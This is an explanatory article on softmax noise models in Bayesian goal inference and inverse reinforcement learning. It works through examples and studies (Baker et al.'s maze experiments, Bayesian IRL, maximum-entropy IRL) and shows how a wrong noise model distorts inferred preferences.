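# Inferring what people want from noisy behaviour: softmax inverse planning, reward learning, and the cost of a wrong noise model

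## What problem do goal inference and reward learning share?

Inverse planning means inferring a person's goals from their actions. It reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out what to do. Cognitive scientists use it to explain how people read one another's intentions. Computer scientists, who mostly call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), use it to have machines learn what people want by watching them act, because writing those wants down as a numerical objective is often very hard. People make mistakes, so both groups need an assumption about how behaviour departs from the best available choice. They usually assume a softmax formula, in which one number, the rationality parameter, sets how often to expect mistakes.

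Suppose a person leaves an office and walks towards a café. One step short of the door they stop, turn round, walk back past the office and go into a shop. What did they want? *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a similar puzzle, in which a woman pauses in the street, turns and runs the other way. She may be acting erratically on her way to a single goal. She may have changed her mind, or finished an errand that the onlooker missed. In the café example, the person may also have wanted the café throughout, but gone to the shop after seeing a "closed" sign on the café door.

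### The walk as a decision process

The standard way to make the question precise is to use a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines the parts of an MDP in general terms, and the street example contains an instance of each.

A state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next, which here is just the walker's position. An action is something the walker can do in a state, such as step east or step west. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. On an empty pavement, a step east always moves the walker one place east. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action and represents what the walker wants. In this example, each step has a reward of −0.5 until the walker reaches the place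 they want, and the reward is 0 after that. A walker who wants the café and a walker who wants the shop therefore have different reward functions on the same street. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of its undiscounted value. This street is short, so the example uses γ = 1, which ignores delay.

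A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The action value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward that the walker can expect after taking action a in state s and then following some stated plan. If the plan is to act perfectly from then on,

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the state that follows and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Put the café five steps east of the office and the shop two steps west. For a walker who wants the café, stepping east from the office is worth −2.5, the cost of five steps. Stepping west is worth −3.5, because the walker pays for the wrong step and then for six more. The gap is 1, and it stays 1 all along the street, since a wrong step always costs itself plus the step that undoes it.

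### Softmax choice and Bayes' rule

A perfect planner would never take the worse action. Softmax choice, or Boltzmann choice, makes the worse action less likely without ruling it out:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

The probability of each action is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions in that state. The rationality parameter β sets the noise, from random choice at β = 0 to near-perfect choice when β is very large. If two actions differ in value by 1, a person chooses the better one with probability 0.50 at β = 0, 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 5.

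Terminology and model details vary between papers. Skalse and Abate call β the temperature, a word that elsewhere means 1/β. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, write β as α. Their actor also expects to keep making noisy choices, whereas the action value above is calculated as if every later choice will be perfect.

The formula assumes that, for a given β, the chance of a mistake depends only on the differences in value between the available actions, so it doesn't matter whether the person made the same mistake yesterday. People make a mistake less often the more value it loses. At β = 1, with two actions to choose from, a person takes the worse one 27% of the time if its value is lower by 1, and about 5% of the time if it is lower by 3.

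Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is how plausible the goal was before the walk began. The term before it, the likelihood, is the product of the softmax probabilities of all the steps, assuming this goal is the true one.

With equal priors on the café and the shop and β = 1, each step east multiplies the odds on the café by 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7, and each step west divides them by the same amount. After four steps east, the odds are about 55 to 1 for the café, a probability of 0.98. The walk back to the office returns the odds to even. Two more steps west bring the walker to the shop, with odds of about 7 to 1 for the shop, a probability of 0.88. At β = 5, the same walk ends with odds of 22,000 to 1 for the shop.

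That last figure looks more decisive than it is. At β = 5, a person who wanted the shop would take this route about twice in a billion walks, because it includes four wrong steps. The shop is more probable than the café only because the route would include six wrong steps for someone who wanted the café. Bayes' rule compares only the explanations on the list, which left out the possibility that the café was closed.

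The rule works for reward functions as well as for a short list of goals, and it then gives a probability for every candidate reward. Bayesian IRL applies the rule this way, and maximum-entropy IRL uses a closely related softmax. The arithmetic in the two fields is much the same. According to *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), the remaining difference is that IRL looks for a reward that makes the behaviour approximately optimal, while Bayesian inverse planning inverts an explicit model of an imperfect planner, typically over a finite set of goals.

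### Random noise and systematic bias

Some departures from the best course of action are random. Someone walking to a café might look at their phone and go two steps past the door one day, then stop short of it the next. The softmax suits slips like these, which have no preferred direction and still leave most of a person's visits, over many walks, going to the place they like. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) adopts the softmax as a common choice in both goal inference and reward learning that can account for "non-systematic deviations from optimality", and notes that it does not cover other forms of approximate rationality.

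A systematic bias is an error that recurs in the same direction in the same circumstances. In Evans and colleagues' version of the street scene, Alice sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but passes a donut store on the way and eats there instead. Her path is inefficient if she wanted donuts all along, because an identical donut store is slightly nearer to her starting point, and it is also inefficient if she wanted the café, because she never gets there.

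Alice's behaviour makes sense if she discounts the future hyperbolically, for instance by multiplying the value of anything d days away by 1/(1 + d). She would then take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her today. She would also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch when day 30 arrived. Likewise, she prefers the café from a distance but the donut store once she is close to it, and she does not anticipate the switch.

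Suppose Alice makes this walk every evening for a week and eats donuts each time, while an onlooker records only where she eats. The onlooker assumes softmax choice with β = 1 and considers two hypotheses: she values the donuts more by 1, or she values the café more by 1. Each donut dinner multiplies the odds on donuts by about 2.7, so seven dinners raise even odds to about 1,100 to 1. Evans and colleagues treat the preference she holds before temptation gets close as her real one. If that is right, the onlooker is wrong and becomes more confident every evening, whereas the extra evenings would have helped if her errors had been random.

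The onlooker is using a misspecified model. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* defines a model as well specified if the distribution that generated the data belongs to the family of distributions the model allows, and misspecified otherwise. Here, that family has to contain the right link between reward and behaviour. For any β above 0, a softmax chooser picks the better of two options more than half the time, so no such β predicts a steady habit of donut dinners from someone who prefers the café. A false reward that ranks donuts first does predict the habit, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

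Steinhardt and Evans argue more generally that machine learning is good at predicting signals it can observe, but offers much less assurance about the hidden variables behind them, such as a person's preferences. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

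### The observer and the actor

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models, which predict what people will do given their goals and beliefs, from inverse models, which infer goals and beliefs from what people do. Everyone has some inverse model of other people, and psychologists study the observer to describe that model.

Baker and colleagues tested softmax inverse planning on animated figures in simple mazes. They made up the figures' paths themselves, so the figures had no real goals, and they judged the model by how well its output matched viewers' ratings of where each figure was heading. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) puts the same two equations to practical use by designing animations that an audience will read as one character helping another. An animator needs to know what viewers will conclude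 about a character and doesn't need to know what the character truly wants.

Reward learning studies the actor. The reward learner hopes there is a fact about what Alice values and tries to infer a reward that matches it. But the data contain only her actions, and outside laboratory tasks where an experimenter sets the payoffs, there is usually nothing independent to check the answer against. Ho and Griffiths add that psychologists try to explain how people draw quick conclusions from a few observations and a lot of background knowledge, while engineers often fit large sets of expert demonstrations. Alice's week shows that large data sets help with noise but do not correct bias.

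The same formula can therefore describe observers well even if it describes actors poorly. This happens if people assume that others act more sensibly than they really do, and there is decent evidence for that. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, showed participants 47 choices by hypothetical people, such as one candy picked over a bundle of four others, and asked them to rank the choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular item. A softmax model inverted with Bayes' rule predicted the rankings. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, give the correlation as 0.98 when the items were candies and 0.90 to 0.93 when they were electric shocks. In a further experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people do not expect others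 to maximise perfectly, which roughly matches a softmax with a moderate β.

To study the actor's side, Liu and colleagues used a data set of people's own choices between gambles. Over 9,831 problems, the share of people who took a gamble had a correlation of only 0.48 with the predictions of a rule that always takes the higher expected value.

The two correlations come from different tasks, so the gap between them does not measure irrationality. The expected-value rule makes all-or-nothing predictions, so even a pure softmax chooser would fall short of a perfect score. The pattern in the errors is better evidence of bias. People tend to seek risk when a gain is improbable and avoid it when a gain is likely, and the reverse holds for losses. Random errors would not produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich (2006) that compares predictions and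 choices on the same kind of task. People who predicted others' gambles expected the same tendencies they showed in their own choices, but weaker, so their predictions were closer to risk neutrality than the actual choices were.

Baker and colleagues considered two possibilities. People may navigate a simple maze almost optimally, in which case observers are right to assume that they do. Alternatively, the observer's model may be simpler than the behaviour, as people's intuitive physics is simpler than real physics. The researchers could not tell from their ratings which was true, but they did not need to know for their purpose.

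Skalse and Abate point out that when the aim is only to imitate a demonstrator, an inferred reward can be false and still be useful if it helps the imitation, but it has to be right when the aim is to find out what someone wants. They also doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of misspecification, so they ask whether a mostly accurate model gives a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the reward.

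## How does Bayesian inverse planning infer a goal from a noisy path?

The model that Baker and colleagues tested on maze animations has two parts. A planner calculates how probable every path is under each possible goal, and Bayes' rule turns those probabilities into a judgement about the goal. The same three researchers, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, had worked towards it in two earlier conference papers. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) set out the softmax planner and applied it to a mouse looking for cheese. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (2007) gave fuller equations and reported two experiments very close to the first two described below.

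### The planner

The first mazes were grids 17 squares wide and 9 high, with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. In the MDP, the state includes the moving figure's position and the layout around it. The figure can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that a wall does not block, and every move succeeds. Staying put or taking a straight step costs 1, and a diagonal step costs √2. Costs stop when the figure reaches its goal and are not discounted, so the best plan is the shortest path.

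The model assumes that the observer knows all of these costs and must infer only the goal. Knowing the costs also fixes the scale of β, which is necessary for estimating it.

For each goal, three equations define the planner:

V(s) = Σ P(a | s) × Q(s, a), summed over the actions a

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + V(s′)

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

V(s) is the total cost the figure expects to incur between square s and the goal, written as a negative number. C(s, a) is the cost of one move, also negative, and s′ is the square where the move ends. At the goal, V is 0. The action value in the café example assumed perfect choices after the next step, but here V averages over good and bad choices, so the figure plans on the expectation that it will keep making mistakes.

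The values and the choice probabilities are defined in terms of each other, so dynamic programming starts with a guess at the values and improves it repeatedly. Suppose the figure is one square from its goal, has only two options (step onto the goal or stay put) and has β = 1. If we first guess that V is 0 for its current square, both options appear to be worth −1, so the softmax gives each a probability of one half, and V becomes −1. Staying is now worth −2 and stepping is worth −1, so the softmax gives stepping a probability of 0.73, and V becomes −1.27. Another round gives −1.28, after which V barely changes.

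At that point the figure steps onto the goal with probability 0.78. If it expected to act perfectly from the next move on, the probability would be only 0.73, because waiting is slightly less bad for someone who doesn't expect to dither again.

### Two goals and three steps

A corridor with goal A at one end and goal B at the other illustrates the second part. Before seeing any steps, an onlooker considers the two goals equally likely. A step towards the true goal has a value 2 higher than a step towards the other.

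As on the street with the café, each step towards A multiplies the odds on A by the ratio of two softmax probabilities, which here is exp(2β), and each step towards B divides them by the same ratio. The log odds on A therefore rise or fall by 2β with each step.

The figure takes two steps towards A and one back. The log-odds for A are now 2β + 2β − 2β, or 2β, which gives

P(A | steps) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β))

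At β = 0.5 this is 0.73, and at β = 2 it is 0.98. Both onlookers saw the same three steps, but the one who assumes β = 0.5 expects many mistakes and so learns little from each step.

The last step should surprise the onlooker who assumes β = 2, though, because at that setting someone heading for A turns back less than 2% of the time. The figure may have changed its goal.

### What a turn back can mean

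Baker and colleagues compared four models that differ in what they allow a goal to be. All four use the same softmax planner.

Under the fixed-goal model (M1), the figure has one goal from start to finish, so only noise can account for a detour. The onlooker in the corridor was using this model.

The changing-goal model (M2) adds a small probability, γ, that the figure switches goals after any step. The onlooker updates in two stages. Some of the probability on each goal first leaks to the others, in case of a switch, and then the latest step counts for or against each goal as before:

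P(goal now | all steps) ∝ P(latest step | goal now) × Σ P(goal now | previous goal) × P(previous goal | earlier steps)

In the corridor example, with β = 2 and a one-in-ten chance that the goal switches between steps, the probability of A is above 0.99 after two steps towards A. After the step back, it falls to 0.14, because a change of mind is a much better explanation than a 2% slip. Looking back after all three steps, the onlooker still assigns a probability of 0.98 to A having been the goal at the second step.

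A simple heuristic (H) uses only the last movement. Baker and colleagues treated it as the extreme case of the changing-goal model, in which the figure can pick any goal afresh after every step. In the corridor, H gives A a probability of 0.02. The probability of A can therefore be 0.98, 0.14 or 0.02 for the same steps and the same β, depending on what the onlooker assumes about goals.

In the subgoal model (M3), the figure may have to pass through a particular square before going on to its final goal. A parameter κ sets the prior probability of such a subgoal. An onlooker could then explain any wobble in a path by inventing a subgoal where it happened. Bayes' rule limits this because the prior is spread over many possible subgoals, so each one is improbable at first. Suppose the prior probability of a subgoal is 0.6, spread evenly over the 136 squares of a grid, and the prior probability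 of a plain goal is 0.4. Relative to a plain goal, the odds against a subgoal at any one square start at about 91 to 1. If each path through that square is ten times as probable with the subgoal as without it, the odds are still 9 to 1 against after one path, about even after two, and 11 to 1 in favour after three.

People's judgements build up in a similar way. In the mouse experiment, Baker and colleagues had sixteen people watch a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points. In one condition, the mouse always went first to the same unmarked spot in the middle of the box. Viewers then predicted its route from a new starting point. After one run, they expected it to go straight to the cheese, and with each further run they became more confident that it would go to the spot first.

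The same paper applied the model to a well-known finding about infants by Gergely and colleagues. Infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When the obstacle was removed and the circle still took the curved path, they looked longer, as if surprised. Infants who had first seen the curved path without an obstacle looked equally long at straight and curved paths. In the model, an unnecessary curve is evidence of a more complicated goal, so seeing the curve again is not surprising.

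### Three experiments

In Experiment 1, sixteen people watched 99 short animations. The researchers told them that scientists had filmed intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Every animation stopped partway, and participants picked the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to sum to 1, averaged them across people, and correlated the averages with each model's probabilities. They used cross-validation, which scores a model on data left out of the fitting, so that an extra parameter alone would not improve a model's score.

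The wall sometimes had a gap in it. If an alien went round the wall when it could have taken a short cut to B through the gap, participants rated B as a less likely goal than they did when the wall was solid. The planner predicts this judgement about the untaken route, because going round is an inefficient way to reach B when the gap is open.

The changing-goal model had the highest correlation with the ratings, 0.97, followed by the last-movement heuristic at 0.96, the subgoal model at 0.93 and the fixed-goal model at 0.82. The scores are close because most of the paths were easy to interpret under any of the models. The trials with a gap distinguished the models better. At the tenth step, the alien's latest move fitted A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the alien had gone round the wall earlier, whereas the heuristic gave them about equal probability.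 If the alien then turned clearly towards B, participants switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability, because all the earlier steps were evidence against B.

In Experiment 2, sixteen people judged the alien's goal in hindsight. They saw 95 stimuli showing the longer paths and rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier, marked point. A model with one goal for the whole path has to give the same ratings at every point, but people's ratings varied along the path. The correlations for the fixed-goal and subgoal models dropped to 0.57 and 0.58, while the changing-goal model scored 0.95 and the heuristic 0.91.

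Experiment 3 turned to prediction. Twenty-three people watched an alien travel to the same place from several starting points, then rated two possible routes from a new start, one direct and one through a suspected errand. The onlooker model predicts by averaging over goals:

P(new path | old paths) = Σ P(new path | goal) × P(goal | old paths)

The subgoal model did best here, with a correlation of 0.96. The fixed-goal model scored −0.03 because it always predicts the direct route. Baker and colleagues extended the changing-goal model and the heuristic to make predictions, but both reached only 0.54. These models treat a detour as a whim, so they predict new detours in other places on the next journey. Participants instead expected the alien to repeat the same detour, and they expected this more strongly the further it had gone out of its way.

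| Model | Exp. 1 correlation | Exp. 1 best β | Exp. 2 correlation | Exp. 2 best β | Exp. 3 correlation | Exp. 3 best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal (M1) | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.5 | −0.03 | – |
| Changing goal (M2) | 0.97 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.54 | – |
| Subgoal (M3) | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 5.0 |
| Last movement (H) | 0.96 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 0.54 | – |

### What the fitted β measured

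The best values of β in Experiment 1 range from 0.5 to 2.5, even though they come from the same animations and ratings. This difference is large in practice. If one of two steps has a value 2 higher than the other, an actor with β = 0.5 takes the lower-value step 27% of the time, compared with about 2% for an actor with β = 2.0.

The aliens' behaviour was the same whichever model was used. If the onlooker assumes a single fixed goal, every detour has to be a mistake, and a low β makes mistakes common enough to explain the paths. If the onlooker allows for changes of mind or errands, most detours have a reason and less of the path has to be treated as noise. So β measured what the goal model left out, as well as any randomness that people saw in the actor. A low β may therefore reflect a goal the model doesn't include, rather than carelessness.

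The exact values of β are less reliable than the direction of the change. For the first experiment of 2007, Baker and colleagues reported the fixed-goal model's correlation with the ratings at six values of β. The correlation was 0.82 at β = 0.25, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.81 at 2.0, so changing β barely affected the fit. The changing-goal model was somewhat more sensitive to β. With a one-in-four chance of a goal switch, its correlation rose from 0.92 at β = 0.25 to 0.98 at 2.0. In the third experiment of 2009, the subgoal model had a very high correlation at any β of 2.0 or more, so its best value of 5.0 is also a loose estimate.

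Baker and colleagues write that all the models fitted best with a lower β in Experiment 2 than before, but their plotted values show a fall only for the changing-goal model, from 2.0 to 0.5, and the subgoal model, from 2.5 to 1.0. They suggest that people may have expected noisier aliens because the new instructions said the scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. Alternatively, judging in hindsight may have been harder, leaving people less sure of their own answers. An unsure participant gives ratings closer to even, and a low β produces probabilities closer to even, so a low fitted β could reflect doubt about the actor or doubt about one's own judgement.

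### Onlookers and walkers

None of this shows that people act by softmax, because the experimenters drew the paths themselves and fitted β to onlookers' judgments. Baker (2012) explains in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* that the framework requires observers to expect roughly rational behaviour and to look for the beliefs and desires that would make an action sensible, but does not require people to plan or act rationally in all circumstances.

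One of the 2009 analyses shows that a model can predict onlookers' ratings well but the figure's path poorly. Baker and colleagues calculated the probability each model gave to the paths, without using the ratings. In all three experiments, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also matched people's ratings best. This is decent evidence that people choose the kind of goal that suits the behaviour they have been watching. The two rankings differed below first place, though. In Experiment 1, the last-movement heuristic came second on the ratings but gave the paths the lowest probability of any model, with a log probability of −778.5 against −641.9 for the changing-goal model.

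The model also included information that participants never received, including the cost of each step and the rule that every move succeeds. Baker and colleagues thought it plausible that people already make these assumptions, and that they also assume actors choose probabilistically according to expected value. They called for explicit tests of all three. They also proposed measuring how people plan their own routes in a maze, inverting a model of that planning, and testing whether it predicts how the same people interpret someone else's route.

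Research on infants gives some support to the assumption about costs. Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed babies a figure that reached two goals equally often but put more effort into reaching one of them. The babies expected it to prefer the goal that had taken more effort. This held in three experiments, which conveyed cost through the height, width or steepness of the path. Counting visits would have given a tie, so the infants must have been using something like the planner's trade-off between cost and reward. The experiments don't show what sort of noise infants allow for, if any.

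### When the actor does not know everything

In the 2009 model the figure always knows the whole maze, so it can't turn round because it has just learned something new. People often do this, like the walker who saw the "closed" sign on the café. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) added beliefs to the model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* and tested it on stories about food trucks.

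A student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck nearby. A building hides a second parking spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most, even though no Mexican truck is in the scene, and that he had probably expected to find one behind the building.

The reasoning depends on costs. If he liked Korean food best, he would not have paid for the extra walk, and if he liked Lebanese food best, he would have stopped when he got there. To capture this, the researchers replaced the MDP with a partially observable one, in which the actor sees only what is in his line of sight and plans on the basis of what he believes. For a single action, the inference is

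P(beliefs, desires, percepts, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

Read from right to left, the formula starts with the onlooker's guess about what the student believes and wants and where the trucks are. The onlooker then works out what the student can see from where he stands, and how that should change the student's beliefs. Only the last stage uses the softmax, which turns the student's updated belief and desires into a probability for each action. The researchers again fitted β to the participants' judgements.

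They compared this model with three rivals. The first assumed that the student always knows where the trucks are, much as the 2009 models did. The second put no penalty on walking, so a long detour was no evidence of a strong desire. The third did not represent a mind at all and predicted ratings directly from features of the movement, with 10 fitted weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second. The full model matched people's judgements closely in both experiments, and the comparisons showed what each part contributed. For example, the first rival cannot represent a mistaken belief, so it would have to treat the walk past the Korean truck and back as wasted steps. In later models, observers can also allow for mistaken plans.

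All of these studies evaluate a model by comparing its inferences with onlookers' judgments. Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, pointed out that the earlier stimuli were usually handcrafted, and collected real behaviour instead. They recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through six mazes and obtained 687 complete paths. In some trials, people saw the whole maze and its one exit. In others, they saw the whole maze but did not know which of four exits was theirs. In a third kind of trial, they knew where the exit was but could see no more than three squares around them.

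When people could see everything, over 83% of their paths were within 20% of the shortest possible length. Baker and colleagues had left open whether people get around simple mazes nearly optimally, and it seems that they do as long as the maze is in full view. When they had to search for the right exit, under 8% of paths were that short, and when they could see only their immediate surroundings, about 32% were.

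Pöppel and Kopp then tested how well several onlooker models could predict each person's next step. When people were searching for the right exit, a model that assumed they had full knowledge had an average error score of 75.4 (lower is better), against 50.9 for one that allowed for uncertainty about the exits. But allowing for every kind of uncertainty at once made predictions vague, so when people had full information, the most general model scored 29.1, against 13.8 for the one that assumed full knowledge. The best results overall came from starting with the simplest assumption and switching to another when the person's behaviour became too surprising.

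This is a better test of the framework than ratings of invented paths, but it doesn't test the softmax. Pöppel and Kopp set β to 1.5 and used the same softmax in every model, so they compared assumptions about what people knew rather than how they err. Some of the detours also look nothing like independent slips. Only seven people completed one version of the sixth maze with most of the layout hidden. They tended to head straight for the exit, and almost all walked into the same dead end.

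## How is the same softmax used to learn a reward from imperfect demonstrations?

Baker and colleagues gave their onlooker model three possible goals and the cost of every step. A reward learner is usually given neither. It is given the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP, along with recordings of someone acting in it, and must infer how much the person values each state. Every assignment of numbers to states is a candidate reward, and many fit the recordings. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any recording, because it makes every action equally good.

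### A probability for every reward

Bayes' rule is still easy to apply with one unknown number. Let w be how much more a walker values the café than the shop, and suppose every value between −3 and 3 is equally plausible at first. Over five evenings, the walker goes to the café four times and the shop once. At β = 1, the likelihood is p⁴(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). The posterior peaks at w = 1.39 and gives a probability of 0.92 that the walker prefers the café. But 90% of the probability lies between −0.2 and 2.8, so we learn much more from five evenings about which place the walker prefers than about how strongly.

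Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied the same rule to whole reward functions. Their likelihood for a recording of states and actions is

P(recording | R) = product over steps of exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where Q is the optimal action value under the candidate reward R. Multiplying the steps together is legitimate only if each action depends on the current state and nothing earlier. Ramachandran and Amir therefore assume that the expert follows one unchanging policy and isn't exploring.

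The prior can include knowledge about the task. If most states probably don't matter, a bell-shaped or similar prior centred on zero is suitable. If there are a few goals and the other states are worth little, a prior with peaks at the high and low ends is better. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, showed that a flat prior isn't neutral, because when rewards are drawn from it, some policies are optimal more often than others.

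A learner could find the posterior for w by checking a few hundred values. With 100 states and ten candidate values for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ rewards to check. Ramachandran and Amir instead take a random walk through the space of rewards:

1. Pick a reward at random and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a small change to the reward at one state.
3. Check whether the old policy is still optimal, and if not, repair it with a few steps of planning.
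4. Move to the new reward if it has a higher posterior probability. If it has a lower one, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.

In the long run, the walk visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only ratios of probabilities, which avoids summing the posterior over all reward functions. The average of the visited reward functions estimates the posterior mean. Planning with that mean gives the policy with the lowest expected loss, because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards.

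Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using two simulated experts. One had learned by trial and error and stopped a little short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered the reward more accurately than an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which looks for a reward that makes the expert exactly optimal. Neither expert's errors followed a softmax, so the method tolerated some mismatch between its noise model and the expert's behaviour, though both experts were close to optimal.

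### Matching what the driver does on average

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, came to an exponential formula from a different direction. They wanted to learn the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose road network has over 300,000 segments. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumed that its reward is a weighted sum of them:

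reward(path) = θ · f(path)

Here f(path) lists the feature counts and θ lists the weights to be learned. If a learner's routes have the same average feature counts as the driver's, both earn the same expected reward, whatever the true weights are. So the learner can aim to match the driver's averages.

However, many distributions over routes can match these averages. Suppose three routes have zero, one and two left turns, and a driver averages half a left turn per trip. The driver could take the first route three-quarters of the time and the third the rest, or split trips equally between the first and second. Of the distributions that match, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, −Σ P log P. It is the most evenly spread, so it adds no preference that the averages don't require.

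The exponential comes from the logarithm in the entropy. Maximising entropy under these constraints means attaching a multiplier θ to each feature average, and a multiplier λ to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative for each path to zero gives

−log P(path) − 1 + θ · f(path) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(path) ∝ exp(θ · f(path))

The multipliers are the reward weights. In the example, the weight on a left turn is −0.83, and the three routes have probabilities of 0.616, 0.268 and 0.116. There is no separate β, because scaling θ has the same effect as changing β.

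The same weights also make the recorded paths as probable as possible. To find them, the learner climbs the gradient of the log-likelihood:

gradient = observed average features − average features the model predicts

Learning starts at θ = 0, where all three routes are equally likely and the model predicts an average of one left turn per trip. The driver averages half a left turn per trip, so the gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the weight θ falls. It stops falling when the model's prediction matches the driver's average.

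The taxi data covered 25 drivers and more than 100,000 miles. On trips left out of the training set, the path model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the action-by-action softmax of Bayesian IRL and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. On a typical held-out trip, the real route was nearly three times as probable under the path model as under the action model. These results concern only prediction, because Ziebart and colleagues had no independent measure of what the drivers valued.

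### Three places to put the softmax

The path model and the action model can disagree even when all routes are equally good. In an example from Ziebart and colleagues, three equally rewarding routes lead from A to B. The first junction offers two branches, and one of them divides again later. The path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action model gives one half to the undivided route and a quarter to each of the other two. The action model's probabilities change on the way back because the junctions come in a different order.

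The path model has its own difficulty with chance events because it treats their outcomes as something the actor can choose. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by maximising the entropy of each action given only what the actor has seen so far. This gives a softmax over "soft" values. This table shows the three versions, where E is the average over random outcomes.

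| Softmax over | Probability proportional to | How to calculate the value |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal action values | exp(β Qopt(s, a)) | Qopt(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Qopt(s′, a′) ] |
| Soft action values | exp(β Qsoft(s, a)) | Qsoft(s, a) = E[ r + γ Vsoft(s′) ], with Vsoft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Qsoft(s, a)) |
| Whole trajectories | exp(β × total reward) × chance of the path's random outcomes | Add up the rewards along the path |

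The soft value of a state is the average value of the actor's noisy choices there, plus the entropy of those choices divided by β. This entropy bonus makes the soft value of a state with several decent options higher than the value of its best option. Baker and colleagues' planner also averages over later noisy choices, but doesn't add the bonus.

Suppose one street leads to a café worth 1.0 and another leads to a food court with three stalls worth 0.8 each. Take β = 1 and ignore the walking. The café is the optimal choice, and with optimal action values the walker takes the café street with probability 0.55. With soft values, the food court is worth 0.8 + log 3, or about 1.9, and the probability of taking the café street drops to 0.29. The trajectory version also gives 0.29, because three of the four possible paths end at a stall. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement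 Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains that the soft and trajectory versions coincide when each action has only one possible outcome.

The choice between optimal and soft values matters a lot when the learner infers rewards from someone's choices. If someone goes to the food court 70% of the time, a learner using optimal values infers that each stall is worth 0.85 more than the café, while one using soft values infers that the café is worth 0.25 more than each stall.

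A second example, with a layout from Gleave and Toyer, shows how the soft and trajectory versions differ. A safe path always reaches a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a loss of 100. With β = 1 and no discounting, the soft version makes the shortcut almost impossible, since its expected value is −49.5. The trajectory version gives it a probability of one third. It halves the weight of reaching the goal by the shortcut because that happens only half the time, but the possible loss barely counts against the shortcut.

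*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes another way to derive the soft version, which comes from economics. The actor always chooses the best action, but each action's value includes a random bonus or penalty that only the actor sees, drawn afresh every time from the bell-like Gumbel distribution. The resulting choices follow exactly the softmax probabilities. On this reading, liking the food court makes sense, because at least one of its three stalls is more likely to appeal on a given evening than a single café is.

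Current work uses both of the action-based versions. Lazzati and Metelli treat them, along with perfectly optimal behaviour, as the popular models of how an expert's policy relates to a reward. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the softmax over optimal values standard. They keep it but replace the random walk, which scales poorly because it needs many samples and has to keep replanning. They first fit an approximate distribution over the optimal action values, then calculate the reward from it in one step, without solving a whole planning problem. This let them run Bayesian IRL on two Atari games from raw pixels. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses the soft version, first estimating the person's policy and then solving for a reward. The trajectory version remains common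 where a person actually chooses between complete paths.

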